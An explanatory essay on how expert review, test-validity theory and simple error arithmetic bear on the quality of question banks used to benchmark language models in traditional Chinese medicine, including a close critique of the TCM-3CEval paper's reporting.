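# Expert review as a validity check for question banks that test language models

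## What experts check in a question bank

A question bank is a collection of exam questions with recorded answers. Researchers use these banks to test a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on a specialist subject by counting how many of its answers match the recorded ones. Medicine, law and the sciences all have such banks. Traditional Chinese medicine (TCM), a medical system with its own theory of disease and its own literature, has gained many, including several in 2025 and 2026.

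The people who assemble a question bank often can't judge every question in it, so they ask people qualified in the subject to read the questions and accept, correct or reject them. This is called expert review, and papers often describe it very briefly. *TCM-3CEval* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), whose bank draws on textbooks, classical texts and clinical cases, reports in a single sentence that TCM experts reviewed and revised the exercises to ensure "accuracy and representativeness". Those are separate properties, and checking one does very little to check the other.

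### Items, keys and scores

Each item in a question bank consists of a question, its options if it has any, and its recorded answer. *TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) represents each of its 38,279 items from Chinese licensing exams as a triple (*q*, *C*, *y*), where *q* is the question, *C* is a set of five options labelled A to E, and *y* is the answer key, the set of letters that count as correct. The key usually holds one letter, but in 2,386 items it holds two or more.

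A benchmark is a question bank plus a scoring rule. The main rule in TCMQA is exact match, under which a model earns one point for an item if the set of letters it gives is identical to *y*, and none otherwise. The model's score is the share of items on which it earned the point.

That procedure cannot catch a miskeyed item, one whose recorded answer is wrong. A model that answers such an item correctly loses the point, and a model that gives the recorded answer gains it. In a category of 30 items, one miskeyed item can shift the score by more than three percentage points.

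### How a review runs

The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which produces tests for American medical schools, has a settled routine for expert review that makes a useful comparison. It starts with a blueprint, a plan of what the exam will measure. According to NBME (2026), more than 400 outside experts sit on its committees. They are trained to write questions, write them in their own specialties, and then meet to refine and approve each one, sometimes over several rounds. They check whether the question is relevant and clear, and whether it fairly measures the intended knowledge.

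After approving questions, the board places them in real exams without scoring them, to see whether they are unexpectedly hard or easy and whether they separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. Committees keep rereading questions that are in use and eventually retire them, according to NBME's *Journey of an Item* (2026).

A team building a benchmark for language models chooses sources, drafts items, assigns reviewers, collects their judgements, revises or discards the items they object to, settles disagreements and releases the bank. Drafting may mean copying existing questions. The TCMQA team, for example, used a language model to convert questions from exam papers, many of them PDFs, into structured records, and kept only those with exactly five options and an answer. Such a conversion can introduce errors, such as a dropped "not" or an answer attached to the neighbouring question.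 Practitioners who later answered a sample of the items could flag any that looked defective, and the team excluded flagged items from its final results.

What reviewers look for depends on their instructions. AALHE's *Assessing Knowledge in Medical School* describes a medical school committee whose job was to check exam questions for grammar, structure, clarity, bias and realistic clinical wording. These checks are useful, but a question can pass all of them and still have the wrong answer recorded. So "experts reviewed the items" may mean that they copy-edited the questions, or that they checked the answer key against the source.

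Beck (2020), who examined the use of experts in test development, concludes that when experts contradict one another, there is almost never a criterion for deciding between them. A team can take a vote, let the reviewers talk until one gives way, or ask a senior colleague to decide. Any of these will produce an answer key without establishing who was right. The team can also discard the item, but if it does so every time, the bank will test models only on the parts of the subject that specialists agree about.

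### One item, or the whole set

Reviewers can judge accuracy one item at a time by checking each question against its source. They can judge representativeness, meaning how well the items cover the subject and in what proportions, only by looking at the whole set and counting the items on each topic.

The TCMQA team counted the items in each of ten domains. Practitioners assigned the domains, and an item could have more than one. Of the 4,801 items that three practitioners each answered, they put 41.3% under internal medicine and 31.1% under materia medica, the study of medicinal substances. Only 84 items, or 1.7%, concerned the eyes, ears, nose and throat. Even if all 84 are flawless, they may be too few, depending on what the test is used to show. Huang and colleagues point out that the mix follows the licensing curriculum, which is reasonable for a test of licensing knowledge but offers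 rather little evidence to anyone choosing a model for an eye clinic.

To judge proportions, reviewers need a statement of what the set should contain. A simple example is Shanghai University of Traditional Chinese Medicine's *2020 年中医经典等级考试（I 级）条文范围* (2020), which lists, unit by unit, the classical passages within the scope of a graded exam. A reviewer can use such a list to check which passages have items. The American medical licensing exam goes further. Its committees assess the whole pool of questions and commission new ones where an area is weak, according to *Developing Test Content For the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2009). Test theorists treat this kind of coverage as part of content validity, one of several kinds of test validity.

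### Where the key comes from

Accuracy sounds simpler, but it means agreement with something, and that something differs with the source.

The answer key for a textbook question comes from one edition of the book, so it can go out of date. *TCM-5CEval* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes its items mainly from exercise sets for two generations of Chinese national textbooks, from the 13th and 14th Five-Year Plans. If an answer changed between the two, an item from the earlier set still has the old answer, and a model that learned the newer book is marked wrong. Old exam questions have the same problem. The licensing questions in *LingLanMedBench* (2026) date from 2000 to 2016, and a question from 2000 about drug regulation may well have had a different answer by 2016. A reviewer can catch such changes with fairly little effort by recording each item's edition or year and checking its answer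 against a current source.

Classical texts are harder to check because their wording may be in doubt. The *Shanghan Lun* (usually translated as *Treatise on Cold Damage* or *Discussion of Cold Damage*) is a treatment manual from around the early third century, attributed to the physician Zhang Zhongjing and still studied by TCM students. The Song edition has 398 main paragraphs, while the Kōji version, used in the Japanese guide *傷寒論 各条の解説*, has 65. Scholars still publish comparisons of the wording. *Study on ShangHanLun BianMaiFa (1)* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2011), for example, compares ten articles of a single chapter across editions and commentaries.

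The meaning of a passage may be uncertain even when its characters are known. Ma and Bensky, in *Discussion of Cold Damage with Commentaries for the Clinic*, cite a survey that found nine premodern and thirty modern interpretations of the "six *jing*", the scheme that readers usually think organises the book. They also describe a dispute over the *liang*, an ancient unit used for doses. Physicians have long read it as about 3 grams, but recent archaeological work points to about 15. The classic recipe for Ephedra Decoction has three *liang* of ephedra, which is about 9 grams on the first reading and 45 on the second. Ingredients can be ambiguous too. The textbook chapter *Formulas Pungent in Flavor and Cool in Property for Relieving Exterior Syndromes* discusses two old formulas whose original recipes call for *shaoyao*, peony, without specifying the white root or the red, which physicians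 use for nearly opposite purposes. The chapter argues well for red, but an item that keys "red peony" as the original ingredient treats that interpretation as fact.

Questions drawn from clinical records have a different weakness, because each answer key is one practitioner's decision. In TCM, practitioners sort a patient's signs into a named pattern, a step called pattern differentiation, and the pattern then guides treatment. Two competent practitioners may sort the same signs differently or treat the same pattern with different herbs. *LingLanMedBench* draws its diagnosis and treatment items from more than 13,000 case records by over 300 renowned physicians. Their renown is a reason to take their decisions seriously, but it doesn't make each one the only defensible choice. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), a study of real cases, expert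 raters scored the strongest general-purpose models above the physicians, especially on medical advice and treatment principles. The analysis of prescriptions, however, found discrepancies in herbs, doses and strategy. A benchmark that used the physicians' answers as its key could have marked some of the answers the raters preferred as wrong.

Published records also underrepresent common cases. Ma and Bensky had trouble finding ordinary cases for their book because physicians publish cases to show off skill or an unusual use of a formula. A question bank built from such records can be accurate throughout and still include hardly any of the patients physicians usually see.

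A dataset's label doesn't always show which of these sources the answer key came from. *MTCMB* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes 200 cases in which the model must name the disease and the pattern, and it describes the answers as expert labels from textbooks. Even if the patients are real, the answers to such items have the strengths and faults of a textbook.

### An invented item, and its repair

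The following item is invented for illustration. In traditional Chinese medicine (TCM), "wind-cold" is a pattern, roughly a cold or flu, that practitioners attribute to wind and cold invading the body.

> A patient has chills and a fever. The diagnosis is wind-cold. Which formula should the patient take?
>
> A. Ephedra Decoction (Mahuang Tang)
> B. Cinnamon Twig Decoction (Guizhi Tang)
> C. Pueraria Decoction (Gegen Tang)
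> D. Major Blue Dragon Decoction (Da Qinglong Tang)
> E. Lonicera and Forsythia Powder (Yin Qiao San)
>
> Recorded answer: A

The question looks fine. A hurried reviewer might even find a passage to support it, since *Sweating Method in Shang Han Lun*, by Can and Cheng, quotes clause 51, in which Zhang prescribes Mahuang Tang based on a floating pulse alone. People in the field also readily associate wind-cold with Mahuang Tang. Huang and colleagues pair the two, without mentioning sweating, when they explain what a model should be able to do on TCM-3CEval. They do so in a passing illustration and not in a test item, but a reviewer who remembers the same pairing will accept A without checking further.

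A better method is to ask which patient each option would suit. Yin Qiao San is for illnesses of heat, so the diagnosis rules it out. Guizhi Tang is harder to rule out. In the textbook *Selected Readings from Shanghan Lun*, article 13 gives Guizhi Tang for headache, fever, sweating and aversion to wind, and article 16 forbids it for a patient with a floating, tense pulse and a fever without sweating. Clause 35, in Can and Cheng's translation, gives Mahuang Tang for a similar list of complaints "without perspiration". The commentary in *Selected Readings* classes both conditions as wind-cold, one a "deficiency" form and the other an "excess" form, so the diagnosis in the question isn't enough to choose between the two formulas. The choice depends on whether the patient is sweating, which the question omits.

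Exam convention is a weak defence of this item. Under that convention, candidates assume that a sign is absent unless the question mentions it, so the patient isn't sweating and A is right. But the absence of sweat is itself a finding that a practitioner would have to ask about, and Zhang lists it among the reasons for the formula.

So the reviewer adds "no sweating". This removes B but leaves two close rivals, because Zhang also gives Gegen Tang and Da Qinglong Tang to patients who don't sweat, the former when the neck and back are stiff and the latter when the patient is restless. A full repair would read:

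> A patient has chills, fever, headache, aching joints and some shortness of breath, and is not sweating. The pulse is floating and tight. The neck is not stiff and the patient is calm. Which formula does the *Shanghan Lun* prescribe?

Now A is the only answer that fits. The reviewer could also write a matching question in which the patient sweats, has a floating but relaxed pulse and isn't short of breath, so that B is the correct answer. A model that answers A to both questions has learned the pairing without learning to tell the two cases apart.

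Liang (2012), however, argues in *Discussion of Shanghanlun* that the two conditions can't be completely distinguished and that physicians may use the two formulas together. The *Shanghan Lun* itself includes a half-and-half mixture of the two for mild cases. This is a reason to choose a patient who is a clear-cut case, as the repaired item does, and to name the book in the question.

The repair works because the item is invented, so its author can add whatever signs it needs. If the item came from a patient's record, the missing fact might be impossible to recover. In a study of children with influenza A, *Clinical characteristics, tongue manifestations, and traditional Chinese medicine syndrome patterns*, the working criteria for a wind-cold pattern include fever, aversion to cold, a runny or blocked nose, cough and the look of the tongue, but not sweating. A clinician could apply those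 criteria correctly and still leave a record from which no reviewer can choose between A and B. Adding "no sweating" to that record would mean making up a finding about a real patient, so the honest course is to drop the item or ask a different question about the case.

### Correct by the book and correct about the world

The repair also changed the last sentence of the question from which formula the patient *should take* to which formula the *Shanghan Lun* *prescribes*. The answers can differ. Can and Cheng, writing in London, note that ephedra is prohibited in Britain and suggest a substitute, so a practitioner there who knows the classic perfectly would still not give the patient Mahuang Tang as written.

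The larger difference is over whether the treatment works. *Unraveling the Molecular Mechanism of Traditional Chinese Medicine*, a review of formulas used against viral infections of the airways, gives the indication for Mahuang Tang as chills and fever without sweating, headache, shortness of breath and joint pain. It also reports that the formula reduces fever and other symptoms in patients with seasonal influenza A. Anyone can check the indication in the right book, but checking the effect requires comparing patients who took the formula with similar patients who didn't. A reviewer's knowledge of the *Shanghan Lun*, however deep, can't replace that comparison.

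Reviewers from within a tradition normally certify that an item's answer key agrees with its source. The key to the repaired item would be correct whether or not Mahuang Tang is an effective flu treatment. A licensing exam has good reason to ask what the standard texts prescribe, and a model that helps students of TCM needs to know it. However, a high score on such items does not show that the model gives good medical advice.

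The confusion could do the most harm in safety questions. MTCMB has 50 expert-written multiple-choice items on the safe use of medicines and acupuncture, and 50 fill-in items on toxic herbs, pregnancy and acupuncture. If the answer keys come from the prohibitions that practitioners learn in training, a full score shows that a model can repeat those prohibitions. A reviewer who confirms that the keys match the prohibitions has not tested whether the prohibitions cover the herbs that actually injure people, which is a question for toxicology.

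## What test theory says a panel of judges can establish

Confirming that an answer key matches its source has some value, and test theorists have argued for about seventy years over how much. They were mostly concerned with exams and personality questionnaires for people, but their arguments apply fairly well to language models because in both cases someone counts the answers to a set of questions and then makes a claim about an ability that nobody can observe directly.

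### Content, criterion and construct

The usual vocabulary for validity comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association, which worked from 1950 to 1954 on what testers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two of the committee's members, sets out the scheme.

Content validity is the degree to which a test's items are relevant to its subject and represent it. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, a tester establishes it by defining a "universe" of items and sampling systematically from it. For a benchmark on traditional Chinese medicine, the universe might be every question one could fairly ask about the national textbooks.

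Criterion validity is the degree to which scores agree with or predict an outside measure. To study it, the tester obtains a separate measurement of the same people (or models) and calculates how closely the two sets of numbers correlate. For a medical benchmark, the obvious outside measure is accuracy on real patients. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) proposes taking this measure from hospital records.

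Construct validity is the degree to which scores support claims about the ability the test is said to measure. It matters when neither a universe of items nor an outside measure fully defines that ability. Cronbach and Meehl explain it with an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support the claim that X predicts sweaty palms, but not the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail. The tester therefore needs more results. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition explains those results poorly, so the tester can fairly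 safely reject that explanation.

Skill at pattern differentiation is a construct in this sense. A model could score high on such items by weighing the patient's signs or by recalling the memorised pairing of wind-cold with Mahuang Tang, and nobody can tell which by reading the items. Finding out requires testing the model on matched questions, like the pair about sweating.

Cronbach and Meehl held that a claim is unsubstantiated unless other scientists can see the evidence for it, and that a reference to something "observed by the writer in many clinical cases" is worthless. Stating that experts reviewed the items, without describing the review, is close to that kind of reference.

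### The same score, two claims

Suppose a model gets 85% on a bank of licensing questions. One reader concludes that it knows most of the licensing curriculum, and another that it can safely advise patients. Both rely on the same items, key and score, but the first may be right and the second badly wrong. This is why Cronbach and Meehl thought it naive, in one sense, to ask whether a test is valid: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

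That view is now the official one in American testing. The professional guidelines, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, come from associations of education researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and measurement specialists (NCME). They define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of test scores for proposed uses, and they reject the phrase "the validity of the test". Shepard (2016), who defends this definition, notes that it continues a reform begun in the 1970s. Before then, testers could treat content validity as the proper kind of evidence for an achievement test and leave predictive evidence to other kinds of test. A benchmark paper that offers only expert review roughly follows the older practice.

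The psychologist Samuel Messick did much to bring about the change. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* argues that there is one validity, construct validity, and that evidence about content and criteria contributes to it. Neither expert judgements that the content is relevant nor a single correlation is enough to establish it. Messick says a test can go wrong by leaving out important parts of the ability or by producing scores that depend on something unrelated to it. Reviewers can catch some cases of the second fault by reading the questions, for instance when the wording gives away the answer. Other cases depend on who takes the test. One of Messick's examples is a sight-reading exam in which some of the musicians have already practised the piece. An examiner could not detect this from the sheet music. The equivalent for a language model is contamination, the presence of test items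 or their answers in its training data.

Michael Kane, another test theorist, turned these ideas into something closer to a working method, and Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, is the standard statement of it. The tester writes out the chain of inferences that leads from the answers on the page to the final conclusion, and then asks whether the chain is complete and coherent and whether each step is plausible. For a TCM benchmark, the chain might run like this:

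1. The model earned its points by giving correct answers, and lost them by giving wrong ones.
2. It would have scored about the same on other questions from the same subject.
3. A model that answers such questions well also handles real patients well.
4. A clinic should therefore use it.

Expert review bears mainly on step 1, though it can help with step 2 if the reviewers also judge coverage. It offers very little for step 3, and step 4 involves costs and risks that appear nowhere in the question bank. Someone who claims only that the model can answer licensing questions can stop at step 2, and a careful review may provide much of the evidence they need.

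A tester who writes out the chain can still miss a step. Kane listed seven assumptions behind a placement test that sends students to either remedial algebra or calculus. Messick noticed that none of them concerned adding the item scores into a total. A total lets a student who is strong in some algebra skills make up for being very weak in others, which may be a poor way to choose a course. On a benchmark, likewise, a model that is excellent on herbal formulas and poor on drug safety can get the same total as one that is decent at both, and checking individual items will not reveal this.

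### Opinion about questions, data about answers

Validating a test against an outside measure still requires expert judgement. The educational psychologist Robert Ebel wrote in 1956 that "one cannot escape from the problem of content validity", a remark that Sireci and Faulkner-Bond (2014) quote with approval in *Validity evidence based on test content*. A tester who skips the problem when writing the test faces it again when choosing an outside measure, because somebody has to judge whether that measure is any good. For example, a team could compare a TCM benchmark with the diagnoses in a set of case records, but would still need experts to judge whether those diagnoses were sound.

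Cronbach and Meehl give an example of how shaky an outside measure can be. A psychologist wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a certain drawing are compulsively rigid, and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the standard. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist has rated him rigid because he leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter, though he otherwise seemed rather easy-going. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters.

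Expert reading is the best evidence available for some claims, such as which formula a clause of the *Shanghan Lun* prescribes. Collecting answers from more models wouldn't settle such a question. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond therefore treat content evidence as the foundation of the case for any test of knowledge, including licensing exams.

The objection is that a claim about a score needs data about answers, which a panel's opinion of the questions doesn't provide. In *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, Shaw and Crisp (2011) describe content evidence as tending to be subjective and confirmatory, partly because the experts sometimes had a stake in the test, and as making no use of test scores or the performances behind them. They also quote Cronbach, whose position had become firmer by 1971. He wrote that judgements about content should be limited to the externally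 observable side of testing, and that any claim about what goes on inside the person taking the test is a hypothesis that needs data.

In *Validation of the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale among the Iranian adult population*, Ghasempour, Sharif-Nia and colleagues (2025) translated a ten-item questionnaire designed to measure one thing, self-esteem. Two panels of 12 experts approved every item. The team then collected answers from 533 adults, and the answers split into two groups, one for positively worded statements and one for negatively worded ones. Earlier studies had found the same split, but the team found it here in the answers, not in the panels' ratings.

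Both sides seem right about different claims. The objection is strong against using a panel to show that a model reasons like a practitioner, but much weaker against using one to show that the answer key agrees with the textbook, since that agreement is a fact about the questions.

The way a team runs the panel also matters. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond warn that judges who know what an item is supposed to measure may unconsciously rate it too generously to please the researchers. Showing judges the recorded answer encourages the same generosity. One remedy is to hide what the items are meant to measure, ask the judges to rate how similar the items are, two at a time, and then check whether items on the same topic are rated as similar. A bank of 450 items contains 101,025 pairs, though, so a team would have to use a sample or a quicker sorting task.

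### Counting the panel's votes

Researchers who develop questionnaires often turn a panel's opinions into numbers. Two measures are common, and both are simple.

Lawshe's content validity ratio starts by asking each expert whether an item is essential. If *n* of *N* experts say yes,

ratio = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone says yes, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. With 10 of 12 experts in favour, it is (10 − 6)/6, or 0.67. The minimum ratio for keeping an item depends on the size of the panel. Ghasempour and colleagues, with 12 experts, used the published minimum of 0.56, so they kept an item with ten votes and would have dropped one with nine, which gives 0.50.

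For the content validity index, experts usually rate each item's relevance from 1 to 4, and the item's index is the share who give it a 3 or a 4. If five of six experts do, the index is 5/6, or 0.83.

Some of that agreement could be luck, so researchers often correct it with a version of kappa, a measure of agreement between raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The correction treats each expert as tossing a coin. The probability that exactly five of six coins come up "relevant" is 6 × 0.5⁶, or about 0.094. The corrected value is then

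(0.833 − 0.094) / (1 − 0.094) ≈ 0.82

Ghasempour and colleagues rate a corrected index above 0.74 as excellent, 0.60 to 0.74 as good and anything lower as poor. For the uncorrected index, they keep items above 0.79, revise those from 0.70 to 0.79 and remove the rest.

Other researchers let the threshold vary with the size of the panel. In *Validation of the Simplified Chinese Clear Communication Index Using Diabetes Education Materials*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) follow the usual advice that all the experts must call an item relevant if there are five or fewer, while the minimum proportion for a larger panel is 0.78. The average proportion across all items should be above 0.90.

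A bank can pass on that average even if the panel rejects many of its items. For example, all five experts on a panel might approve 400 of a bank's 450 items, while only one expert approves each of the other 50. The average would still be 0.91, which passes, although the panel rejected one item in nine.

Very small panels cause a different problem, because one expert's change of mind can take an item from perfect to unacceptable. With two experts the index can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and with three it moves in steps of a third. Suppose half the profession would call an item irrelevant. A random panel of two will still give it a perfect index one time in four, a panel of three one time in eight, and a panel of five one time in 32. The opposite error also happens. An item that 80% of the profession would approve will miss a perfect index from a panel of two more than a third of the time. The chance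 correction doesn't help, because the corrected value is always exactly 1 when every expert approves the item, even on a panel of two. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond recommend at least ten experts.

Jan, Aljasser and colleagues (2026), in *Arabic translation, cultural adaptation, and preliminary validation of the International Olympic Committee*, used two experts to judge an Arabic version of a 14-item form for sports injuries, because few people had the right expertise. They acknowledge that an index from so small a panel may be unstable and inflated. They also report that the items' values ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, but two experts can't produce 0.86, which is the value that six experts out of seven would give. The paper also reports that every item received a 3 or a 4, so every index should have been 1.00. The error probably matters little for the form, but a reader who knows the formula and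 the panel size can catch it in seconds, which is a good argument for always reporting the panel size next to the index.

A benchmark team might avoid a large panel because of the time it would take. Ten experts spending one minute on each of TCMQA's 38,279 items would need about 6,400 hours in total, so the realistic option for a bank of that size is to review a sample.

A larger panel also doesn't help if its members aren't really reading the items. If six reviewers each approve nine items in ten regardless of content, an item will get at least five approvals 89% of the time. The coin-toss correction doesn't account for this because it assumes a careless expert approves only half the time.

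The index measures relevance and Lawshe's ratio measures necessity, so neither shows whether the recorded answer is right. This is their most serious limit for question banks, though it hardly matters for the questionnaire, communication checklist and injury form in these three studies, which have no correct answers to check. The faulty wind-cold question, which never says whether the patient is sweating, is plainly relevant to TCM, and six out of six experts could truthfully say so. A team can ask its panel "Is the key correct?" and calculate the same share from the replies, but it has to ask and report this separately.

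### Topics that nobody wrote a question about

These ratings cover only the questions in the bank, so leaving out a topic such as acupuncture does not lower the average.

Comparing the bank with a blueprint shows the gap, as long as the blueprint lists the topics and gives each a weight. In the following hypothetical bank of 200 items, every expert has rated every item relevant.

| Topic | Weight in blueprint | Items in bank | Share of bank | Average index |
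|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and diagnosis | 25% | 50 | 25% | 1.00 |
| Herbal formulas | 25% | 90 | 45% | 1.00 |
| Single herbs | 20% | 54 | 27% | 1.00 |
| Acupuncture | 20% | 0 | 0% | none |
| Drug safety | 10% | 6 | 3% | 1.00 |

The average index for the whole bank is a perfect 1.00. A fifth of the subject is missing.

Schools in the United States have often made this kind of comparison, because states need to know whether their exams match their curricula. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond describe several methods. One, by Norman Webb, requires at least six items on each main topic and at least one item on at least half of the specific objectives. In the invented bank, drug safety narrowly meets the six-item rule and acupuncture fails it. Another method, by Andrew Porter, measures how far two sets of proportions overlap. For the table, the overlap is the sum of the smaller percentage in each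 row, or 25 + 25 + 20 + 0 + 3 = 73%. Porter gives no pass mark, so somebody has to decide whether 73% is enough for the claim the team wants to make.

Real tests have such gaps too. Alaa and colleagues recount a 1982 check of the Beck Depression Inventory, a widely used questionnaire, against the nine criteria for depression in the American psychiatric manual of the time. The questionnaire covered six criteria well and two only partly, and it left out agitation. Rating the existing questions one by one could not have revealed this omission, because agitation appeared only in the manual.

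A blueprint is also an expert judgement, and people can disagree about its weights. Alaa and colleagues suggest that much of the blueprint for Western medicine already exists, because standard catalogues of diseases, procedures and drugs can serve as the list of topics and hospital records show how often each one comes up. Weights based on frequency would suit a test of everyday practice but not a test of safety, where a rare poisoning may matter more than many colds. Messick notes a similar choice between sampling what people in a field do and sampling what distinguishes its experts. The TCM team that builds a blueprint has to make that choice before anyone can call its bank representative.

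### Errors that get past the reviewers

Some arithmetic shows what determines the number of miskeyed items a reader should expect after a decent review, though nobody can give a general figure. All the rates here are illustrative.

Take a bank of 450 items in which 10% of the keys, or 45, are wrong. Two reviewers read every item, and each catches 60% of the errors. If they work independently, meaning that an error one of them misses is no more likely to escape the other, the share that both miss is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. That leaves

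45 × 0.16 ≈ 7 errors

which is 1.6% of the bank. It's a good result from two fairly mediocre reviewers.

Now suppose that half of the wrong answers come from a textbook that both reviewers learned from and trust. They look at the key, see what the textbook taught them and approve it. Neither catches any of those 22.5 errors (an average, so the half is harmless). They still catch the others at the old rate, so the number left is

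22.5 + 22.5 × 0.16 ≈ 26 errors

Two reviewers with the same training leave 26 errors, almost four times the 7 that two independent reviewers would leave. Adding a third reviewer with the same training only lowers the total to about 24, while a third independent reviewer would lower it from 7 to 3. A reviewer who learned from a different book, or who checks the key against a different source, therefore helps much more than another colleague from the same department.

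The team may not notice the problem. A well-known method, which ecologists also use to count fish, estimates the total number of errors by multiplying the two reviewers' error counts and dividing by the number of errors that both found. Subtracting the errors already found gives the number missed. In the independent case, each reviewer finds 27 errors and about 16 are on both lists, so the estimate is 27 × 27 / 16, or roughly 45, which is correct. With the shared textbook, each finds about 13.5 and about 8 are on both lists. The estimate is then around 23, of which the reviewers have already found 19, so the team would believe that about 4 errors remained when the true number was 26.

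A team can measure the catch rate more directly by planting items it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers find. The planted errors have to resemble the real ones, because a catch rate measured on obvious slips may not hold for subtler errors.

Many teams finish with a spot check, in which someone rereads a random sample. Suppose the checker reads 100 items and finds nothing wrong. The natural reading is that the bank is clean, but it could easily not be. If a proportion *p* of the keys is wrong, the probability of drawing 100 good items in a row from a large bank is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

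*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. In a bank the size of TCMQA, that would allow more than 1,100 miskeyed items. Getting the bound down to 1% takes a clean sample of about 300. A quick rule is to divide 3 by the number of items checked.

This bound assumes that the checker recognises every error in the sample. If the checker catches only 60% of them, the bound rises to about 5%. If the checker trusts the same textbook as the original reviewers, the check is close to useless. In the earlier example, the bank of 450 items still has 26 errors, 22 or 23 of them from the textbook. A checker who shares the reviewers' trust in that book would find nothing wrong in a random 100 items about 60% of the time. A checker who uses a better source, but still catches only 60% of the errors, would find nothing about 2.5% of the time.

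## What benchmark papers report about their expert review

Outsiders can estimate how many errors a review missed only if they have figures such as how many people read the items, how often those reviewers agreed and how much they changed. Papers that introduce TCM benchmarks seldom give these figures. TCM-3CEval, released in March 2025, describes its review in a single sentence, but the rest of the paper has enough detail to test part of what that sentence claims.

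### One sentence for 450 questions

TCM-3CEval has three sets of 150 items each. The first covers basic subjects, with 30 items each on theory, diagnostics, meridians and acupuncture points, herbs, and formulas. The second covers the classics, with 30 items each on the *Shanghan Lun*, two other ancient works, the theory of warm diseases, and the historical schools of TCM. The third is clinical, with 40 items on internal medicine, 40 on surgery, 35 on gynecology and 35 on pediatrics.

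Huang and colleagues write that TCM experts reviewed and revised "each dimension of the exercise set". This could mean that the experts read all 450 items or that they looked over the three sets. The paper doesn't report the number of experts, their qualifications, their instructions, how often they agreed, or how many items they changed or dropped. It also doesn't say whether the same people had picked the items. Two of the eight authors work at a school of acupuncture and massage, so the team may have done some of the review itself.

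A useful report could be very short. This one is invented:

> Working separately, two licensed practitioners who had not chosen the items checked all 450 keys against the textbooks. Each found 25 wrong keys, and 19 were on both lists. We corrected 22 keys and dropped 9 items.

A reader can use these figures to estimate the total number of wrong keys with the two-list method, which gives 25 × 25 / 19, or about 33. The reviewers found 31 between them, so about two are left, provided that they worked independently and the textbooks are right. TCM-3CEval doesn't report how many items its experts changed, so its readers can't make this estimate.

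The number of changed items is probably the easiest of these figures to report, because someone had to make each change in the file. Even a count of zero would be informative, since it would mean either that the items had very few errors or that the experts didn't read them closely.

### Representative of what?

The paper gives more detail about its content, so readers can check how representative the items are. Huang and colleagues say the clinical set covers common diseases in internal medicine, surgery, gynecology and pediatrics, "as well as TCM ophthalmology and otorhinolaryngology" (eyes, and ears, nose and throat). But the next sentence names only four exercise sets that they used, none of them for those last two specialties, and the item table lists the same four. A few questions about red eyes or sore throats may appear under pediatrics or internal medicine, but nobody can get a score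 for either missing specialty.

In the results section, the team describes DeepSeek, the top-scoring model, as ahead "across all five aspects" of clinical decision-making, but the clinical set has only four. The fifth may be a category that the team dropped, or "five" may be a slip, since the other two sets do have five parts.

The question formats also don't quite match the scoring. The basic set is supposed to include fill-in-the-blank and short-answer questions as well as multiple choice. But the team scored models by comparing their chosen option with the correct one, and all the models except one gave very short answers. Either the bank has no open questions or the team didn't score them. This matters quite a lot for the classics, because picking the right reading of a passage from a list is easier than explaining the passage.

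The proportions are also hard to justify. Surgery and internal medicine each make up about 27% of the clinical set, whereas practitioners classified 41% of the sampled licensing questions in TCMQA as internal medicine. A team could reasonably prefer equal numbers because they make subjects easier to compare, but the total score is then roughly an average over textbooks, which differs from a score on the subject as examiners test it or as doctors practise it. Huang and colleagues say that the three-part structure directly matches the standards used in China's physician exams, but they don't derive the number of items on each subject from those standards or explain how they picked 30 or 40 questions from each textbook's exercises.

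In November 2025, eight months later, the same group released a successor, TCM-5CEval, with separate sets for herbal medicine and for non-drug treatments such as acupuncture and massage. In the new paper, Huang and colleagues call these two areas "previously underserved". The first benchmark did include 30 items on meridians and acupuncture points, 7% of the total. Experts had approved its content as representative, but the group soon found it thin on one of the two main kinds of TCM treatment. The experts' approval can therefore hardly have meant that the items covered TCM in sensible proportions.

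### "Real cases"

TCM-3CEval takes its clinical items from textbook exercise sets, although Huang and colleagues write in the abstract that it assesses models through "multidimensional questions and real cases". They acknowledge in the limitations section that the test sets derive mainly from cases in the literature and still need validation against electronic medical records. In the conclusion, they call for clinical data "beyond textbook cases".

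These statements can all be true, since a case in a book may describe a real patient. But the book's author chose that patient, usually to make a point, and tidied up the signs so that students could reach the intended diagnosis. An expert may rightly approve such a case as a fair example of a pattern, but a reader who has seen only the abstract could take that approval to mean that the cases resemble those in a clinic.

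### One item short, three times

The paper gives DeepSeek's accuracy on the three sets as 88.59%, 71.81% and 78.52%. None of these is possible with 150 items. Each item would be worth two thirds of a percentage point, so the nearest possible scores to 88.59% are 88.00% and 88.67%. With 149 items, all three scores come out exactly:

| Set | Reported accuracy | Fraction that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Basic subjects | 88.59% | 132/149 |
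| Classics | 71.81% | 107/149 |
| Clinical | 78.52% | 117/149 |

This calculation isn't in the paper. It assumes that each score is the percentage of items passed, which is how Huang and colleagues describe their scoring. If so, 149 is the only set size up to 150 that can produce a score of 88.59%.

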